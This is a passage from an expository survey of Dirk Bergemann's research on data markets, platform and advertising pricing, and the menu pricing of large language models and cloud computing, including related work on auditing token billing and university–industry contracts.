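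The intermediary also decides whether to sell data on individuals or only on the market as a whole. Individual data let the firm set personal prices. In the example, these prices cost a consumer $1.50 for every dollar they bring the firm. If people's tastes are unrelated, the intermediary has to pay for that harm in full, so it is better off removing the names, which limits the firm to one price for everybody. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan found that the intermediary removes the names exactly when doing so raises the total gain of firm and consumers. If personal data create enough value, for instance by helping people find products that suit them, the intermediary will sell the data with names attached.

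Removing the names from the data would not reduce the loss to the two consumers with the same taste, because the firm would charge them both the same price anyway. These results assume a single intermediary that makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. Competing intermediaries might have to pay more.

### Prices on and off a platform

Large platforms use their data to match consumers with products and earn money from advertising. Bergemann and Bonatti (2023) study how this affects prices when consumers can also buy from the sellers' own websites. Their paper, *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms*, was published in the *American Economic Review* in 2024. In their model, each seller pays the platform a fixed advertising budget. The platform knows what every consumer wants and shows each of them one product.

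They start with a single seller. Suppose half the consumers value quality at $2 a unit and half at $3, and *q* units of quality again cost *q*²/2 dollars to produce. On its own website, the seller cannot tell the two groups apart. Without a platform, it offers one unit of quality for $2 and three units for $8.

Now suppose that a third of the consumers shop on the platform. The seller can show the $2 consumers a product with two units of quality for $4, and the $3 consumers the best product, with three units. But the $3 consumers can look at the website before they buy, so the seller has to offer them as good a deal as they would get there. Good deals on the website now cost the seller more, because they also lower prices on the platform. The seller therefore reduces the quality of the cheap product on its website to half a unit and charges $1 for it, which lets it raise the price of the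 best product to $8.50 in both places. If half of all consumers use the platform, the cheap product disappears from the website, the best one costs $9, and no consumer gains anything.

When there are many sellers, the platform also helps consumers find the right one, and a product of a given quality costs no more on the platform than off it. At given prices, each consumer prefers to be on the platform. But as more consumers join, prices rise both on and off the platform, and even people who never use it are worse off.

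The platform keeps most of the gain because consumers trust its advertisements. They take an advertisement as a sign that the seller is the best one for them, and since searching takes effort, they don't check other sellers. A seller that refuses to pay therefore loses all its customers on the platform.

Bergemann and Bonatti examine two rules that would weaken this position. If the platform has to show every seller's website offers alongside the advertisement, sellers compete for its users and consumers get better deals. The other rule still lets the platform match consumers with their favourite seller, but lets it tell the seller only how a group of consumers ranks the sellers, not how much each person would pay. In the single-seller example, this second rule brings back the original menu of $2 and $8 in both places. The $2 consumers on the platform then get one unit of quality instead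 of two, but the website's offers improve. The rule raises the total value created if fewer than three quarters of consumers use the platform.

These results apply to platforms that make their money from advertising. Bergemann and Bonatti note that incentives differ on a platform like Amazon, which charges sellers a fee on each sale, because sellers may want customers to move to the sellers' own websites to avoid the fee.

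In *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu (2023) compare two ways of selling advertisements, auctions and managed campaigns, in which advertisers set a budget and the platform's software bids for them. They cite estimates that managed campaigns account for over 80% of digital advertising. In their model, these campaigns earn the platform more than auctions do, but they also benefit consumers if enough advertisers compete.

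### Policy positions and evidence

Bergemann has drawn policy conclusions from several of these models. In *Screening and Segmenting*, Bergemann and colleagues warn that blanket restrictions on dividing markets may harm consumers. The warning is based on the division that is best for consumers, which a seller would have little reason to choose on its own. The platform article, by contrast, argues for privacy rules that keep personal details from sellers without making the match between consumers and products worse.

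Bergemann is also one of many co-authors on two broader articles, which he lists among his refereed publications. "Market Design for Personal Data" (2023) appeared in a Yale law journal and has ten authors, including the economists Jacques Crémer and Fiona Scott Morton. It treats data protection as a question of what rules a working market for personal data would need. "The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Privacy Regulation for Consumer Marketing" (2025), led by the marketing economist Jean-Pierre Dubé, is more sceptical of regulation. It argues that personalised marketing is not automatically harmful, and that privacy rules can favour large companies, which can afford compliance and depend less on data from others.

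Models can show that an outcome is possible and what would cause it, but not how large the effects are. This is especially clear for the theorem on price discrimination, which allows almost any division of the gains. Dubé and Sanjog Misra ran a pricing experiment with ZipRecruiter, a site where employers pay to advertise jobs. They estimated that personalised prices would raise profits by 19% compared with the best single price. Customers as a group would lose, although more than 60% of them would pay less. This is roughly what one would expect when the seller chooses the division, and far from the best case for consumers.

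The evidence on platforms is mixed. Robert Donnelly, Ayush Kanodia and Ilya Morozov studied an experiment in which a large online retailer ranked products differently for each visitor. They found that consumers gained substantially, even though the algorithm gave some weight to the retailer's profit. This supports the idea that better matching helps consumers when prices stay the same, but the study does not test whether prices rise as a platform grows.

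Eduardo Mustri, Idris Adjerid and Alessandro Acquisti compared products in targeted advertisements with alternatives from ordinary search results. The advertised products tended to cost more and to come from lower-quality vendors. These findings are hard to reconcile with the basic platform model, in which the advertisement always shows a consumer's best match. Bergemann and Bonatti suggest that the findings fit an extended version, in which smaller sellers with higher margins win advertising space that would otherwise go to better matches.

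## Pricing large language models

Like the data seller in "The Design and Price of Information", the provider of a language model has to price something whose value only the customer knows. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin posted their first paper on this problem in February 2025 as "The Economics of Large Language Models" and had renamed it "Menu Pricing of Large Language Models" by October. The March 2026 revision has a simpler main result, which is that the provider should sell budgets that users spend as they like.

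### Many tasks, one number

Language models read and write text in small units called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and providers usually bill by the token. In the paper, a user has many tasks, and only the user knows what each is worth. More input tokens give the language model more context, and more output tokens let it reason for longer or answer in more detail. The user can also pay for fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the user's own data and improves its work on every task. In the 2025 version, the accuracy of a task with *x* input tokens, *y* output tokens and *z* fine-tuning tokens is

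x^α y^β (b + z)^γ,

where *b* measures how good the model is without fine-tuning. The exponents are positive and add up to less than one, so each further token helps less than the one before.

Bergemann and colleagues found that a single index describes a user's whole demand. If w_i is the value of task *i*, the index is

θ = (∫ w_i^(1/(1−α−β)) di)^(1−α−β),

where the integral averages over all tasks. With α = β = 1/4, this means squaring the value of each task, taking the average, and then taking the square root. Suppose one user values a quarter of the tasks at $4 per point of accuracy and the rest at nothing, while another values every task at $2. The squares average 4 in both cases, so both users have θ = 2.

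Suppose each user has 100 tasks, neither fine-tunes (*b* = 1), and 1,000 tokens of either kind cost 12.5 cents. With tokens counted in thousands, the first user does best to spend 64 input and 64 output tokens on each of 25 tasks, for an accuracy of 8. The second does best to spend 16 of each on all 100 tasks, for an accuracy of 4. Each buys 3.2 million tokens for $400 and gets $800 of value. Any other budget would also be worth the same to both users. Doubling it, for example, would raise the value by 41%.

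In slides from autumn 2025, Bergemann and colleagues extend the index to a wider class of formulas, with one exponent σ in place of α + β. The extension works only if doubling the tokens spent on a task multiplies its accuracy by the same factor, whatever the task and the starting amount. If translation gained little from extra tokens and programming gained a lot, a translator might pay more than a programmer for a small number of tokens and less for a large number, so no single number could rank the two.

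### From the index to a price list

Without the index, the provider would face a notoriously hard problem. Bergemann and Deb (2025) point out in *Robust Pricing for Cloud Computing* that even with two goods, the best menu can contain infinitely many lotteries. The index puts the provider in the same position as the gym, which offers a range of products from basic to generous to customers who differ in one respect. The provider cannot see how users divide tokens among their tasks, but it doesn't need to, because a user who divides them well always gets θ times the quality of the budget.

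The provider improves the plan for users with index θ until one more unit of quality costs

φ(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ),

where F(θ) is the share of users with a lower index and f(θ) is the density of users at θ. The subtracted term accounts for the discounts that, as at the gym, keep heavier users from switching to a smaller plan.

In the 2025 version's main example, users differ in the share of tasks they care about and in how much they value those tasks, with each spread evenly between 0 and 1. All three exponents are 1/4. The provider does best by offering nothing to the 56% of users with an index below 1/3. Only the top 11% buy fine-tuning, compared with 25% if the provider sold everything at cost. The table shows three of the plans, with the example's amounts multiplied by 100.

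| User's index θ | Cost of the tokens | Price of the plan | Paid per $1 of cost | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $6.25 | $20.83 | $3.33 | $14.58 |
| 2/3 | $25.00 | $50.00 | $2.00 | $25.00 |
| 1 | $587.50 | $658.33 | $1.12 | $70.83 |

The provider can sell these plans as committed-spend contracts, in which the buyer pays for a budget in advance and divides it freely. The middle user pays $50 for an account with $25 in it and spends the $25 on tokens priced at what they cost the provider. Prices inside the account have to follow costs so that users choose the mix of input, output and fine-tuning that delivers a given quality at the lowest cost to the provider. If the provider marked up only output tokens, users would use fewer of them, and the same quality would cost more to deliver.

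The 2025 version instead used two-part tariffs, which combine a fixed fee with a price per token. The middle user would pay a $16.67 fee and buy tokens at one-third above cost, again paying $50 in total.

In the same example, a provider that could also control how many tokens go to each task would earn an eighth more. According to the slides, such control would not increase earnings if a user's index gave no information about which tasks the user values more than others. The example does not meet this condition, because only someone who cares about nearly all tasks can have an index close to 1.

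### Whether heavy users pay more per token

The abstract of the 2025 version reports "higher markups for more intensive users". Smolin's employer, the Toulouse School of Economics, gives the opposite impression in its article about the research, *How should AI be priced?* (2026), which says that heavy users pay more overall but may pay less per token on average.

The mathematics supports the article. In the 2025 version, the price of a token is its cost multiplied by θ/φ(θ), which falls as θ rises under a standard assumption about how users are distributed. In the table, the lightest of the three users pays $3.33 per dollar of cost and the heaviest pays $1.12. Only the provider's profit per customer rises, from $14.58 to $70.83. The 2025 abstract is therefore wrong if "markup" has its usual meaning of price relative to cost. The October 2025 version still had the sentence, although the slides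 from that autumn refer to quantity discounts. Bergemann and colleagues dropped the claim from the abstract in March 2026. The article presents the study as Smolin's and does not quote Bergemann.

### Customers who do not know what they will need

Users in the language-model paper know their needs when they choose a plan, whereas customers in Bergemann's two cloud-computing papers, from the same week of February 2025, sign a contract before they learn their needs.

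Bergemann and Deb assume that the provider knows only a customer's average total demand, and look for the contract with the highest guaranteed profit. Suppose that a unit of storage or computing costs the provider $1, and that *q* units of either are worth 2*a*√*q* dollars to the customer. The number *a* measures how much the customer turns out to need that service, and the two values of *a* add up to 20 on average. The best contract charges $400 for 200 units, which the customer can divide between the services, and $1 for each further unit. The provider always earns $200, because it sells the extra units at cost. No contract can guarantee more, because if *a* is certain to be 10 for both services, their value to the customer exceeds the provider's costs by at most $200, and the customer would refuse to pay a larger markup.

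In *Optimal Pricing of Cloud Services*, Bergemann and Wang (2025) assume that the provider also knows how customers' forecasts and needs are distributed. Then customers who expect to need more pay more up front and less per unit. In one example, forecasts range from 1 to 2. A customer with a forecast of 1.25 pays 2.5 times the provider's cost per unit, one with a forecast of 1.5 pays 1.5 times the cost, and one with a forecast of 2 pays just the cost. This multiple is again θ/φ(θ), where θ is the forecast. The provider can collect the same revenue through an upfront fee or a minimum spend, but the minimum spend is better for start-ups short of cash because they can pay later.

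The UK's competition authority began investigating such commitments in 2023 because they might tie customers to one provider. Bergemann and Wang suggest that regulators encourage spot markets, where customers buy computing without a contract, instead of restricting commitments. In their model, a spot market forces the provider to give a discount to customers with high forecasts. However, the model has no rival provider that long commitments could shut out, so its results have little bearing on the authority's main concern.

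### An open-source rival

Bergemann and colleagues also consider a proprietary provider that competes with an open-source model. Anyone can run the open model, so its price falls to the cost of running it. It is cheaper to run than the proprietary model but gains less from fine-tuning, and users can choose a different model for each task.

Users with a low index buy only open-source tokens, while those with a high index buy only from the leader, and as much as they would if the rival did not exist. Users in between might take a small plan from the leader and top it up with open-source tokens, so the leader sells them a plan just large enough to make topping up pointless. According to TSE, this lowers prices for mid-range users. The proof in the slides assumes that fine-tuning does not improve the open model, a strong assumption because users can and do fine-tune open models.

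*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this kind of competition, using data on business use of language models from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of models. Two of the four authors work for Microsoft and one has a post at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models. By mid-2025, about half of firms used more than one model in a given month, but for most of those firms a single model accounted for over 90% of use. This is close to the prediction that nobody splits their spending between the leader and the rival, although the figures count any mix of models, not just mixes of open and closed ones.

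Other OpenRouter data suggest that users sort themselves roughly as predicted. *State of AI* (2026) reports that users choose closed models for high-value tasks and open ones for cheap, high-volume work. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that open models account for about 15% of spending, roughly a third of their share of tokens.

The predicted price cuts are less evident. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, prices changed in 0.9% of weekly observations for closed models and 10.5% for open ones. New closed models often start at their predecessor's price, so customers do get more for their money, but competition among closed providers could also explain that.

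### Price lists and market data

Bergemann and colleagues support their theory mainly by comparing it with the plans that companies offer. In March 2026, Anthropic's paid plans ran from Pro at $20 a month to Max 20x at $200, and all offered the same family of models. If "20x" means 20 times the Pro allowance, a unit of use costs half as much on Max 20x. More advanced models use up the allowance faster, just as expensive tokens use up a budget faster in the theory. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, sells a monthly allowance and charges a fixed price for each request beyond it.

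The theory is consistent with these plans, but the comparison does not test it, because the authors had seen such price lists when they built the theory, and volume discounts have simpler explanations, such as a fixed cost of serving each customer.

The price lists do not fit the theory in one respect, because in January 2025 OpenAI charged more per token for a fine-tuned model than for the same model without fine-tuning. In the theory, the users who fine-tune are heavy users, who pay the lowest markups. According to the 2025 version of the paper, fine-tuning should not make a model more expensive to run. Tokens for fine-tuned models should therefore be cheaper, unless OpenAI's costs differ from those assumed in the paper.

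Software developers, who connect their programs to a model through an interface called an API, usually pay the same price for every token. TSE argues that this is because providers currently care more about growth than profit, since selling tokens at cost creates the most total value. This explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because a menu can be attributed to the pursuit of profit and a flat price to the pursuit of growth. The explanation also requires API prices to be close to cost. Demirer and colleagues found that open models are about 90% cheaper than closed models with similar test scores, so unless the closed models cost about ten times as much to run, their API prices are well above cost.

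Providers may still have reasons to put growth first. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic would together need between $733 billion and $2.79 trillion in annual revenue after ten years to justify their spring 2026 valuations. Peterson also describes possible sources of income other than token sales, such as royalties on drugs discovered with AI. A company that expects such income might sell tokens cheaply to win customers. The pricing theory does not include this motive.

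A better test would measure how users respond to prices. In the theory, a 1% price cut always raises token use by more than 1%. With α = β = 1/4, halving the price quadruples token use. Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run response just above 1%, so halving the price would only about double use. Some of that increase comes from customers who switch between companies offering the same model, so total use probably responds even less. A response below 1% would contradict the condition on accuracy that makes the index possible. But the estimate is preliminary, and customers may respond more once they have time to redesign their software. It also covers only API customers, not people choosing among subscription plans.

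### Whether users can check the bill

All these contracts require an honest count of tokens. Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, point out that users see the text but not how the model produced it. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", while the provider bills for four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". A budget doesn't solve this, because a provider that doubles its count halves what the budget buys.

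Providers could publish the probabilities with which the model chooses each token, so that users can spot implausible splits. Velasco and colleagues show that finding the longest plausible split is then computationally hard, but that a simple method still finds splits long enough to make cheating profitable. They conclude that the price has to depend on the number of characters. "Damascus" has eight letters however the provider splits it. The provider's margin would then vary from token to token, but it could set the price to keep its average margin. Prices would no longer follow costs exactly, which is a drawback for the committed-spend contract.

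*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) proposes keeping billing by the token and having an independent auditor check the counts. The auditor sends the provider a series of prompts and compares each reported count with the number of tokens the model would use on average for the same text. In the paper's experiments, the auditor caught dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 answers, with less than a 5% chance of accusing an honest one. The auditor needs the model's token probabilities, which the owner of a proprietary model might reveal only if the law required it.

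Both papers use open models to simulate dishonest providers, so they show that cheating would be profitable, but not that it happens. Neither remedy fully covers the reasoning that many models do before they answer. Providers bill for this reasoning but often hide the text, so users cannot count its characters either.

### Other work related to AI

"Data-Driven Mechanism Design" (2024), which Bergemann wrote with five co-authors, is about getting people to reveal both their preferences and their information. The first version of the language-model paper cites it as work on language models in search advertising.

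Bergemann wrote *Position* (2026) with Soheil Ghili, who is also at Yale, and Nitzan Mekel-Bobrov of eBay. They argue that many joint research projects between universities and companies never start because academics have to publish while companies have to protect models trained on their own data. In their view, lawyers who negotiate without scientists often mistake this conflict of incentives for a legal dispute.

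Bergemann and colleagues propose a standard contract that separates results produced before training on the company's data from those produced after. Model designs, training code, benchmarks and untrained models would be open to everyone, and the trained model would belong to the company. This would suit a company like eBay, whose advantage lies largely in its data. It would suit an AI developer that competes on model design or training methods less well, because the developer would have to publish the work it most wants to keep secret.
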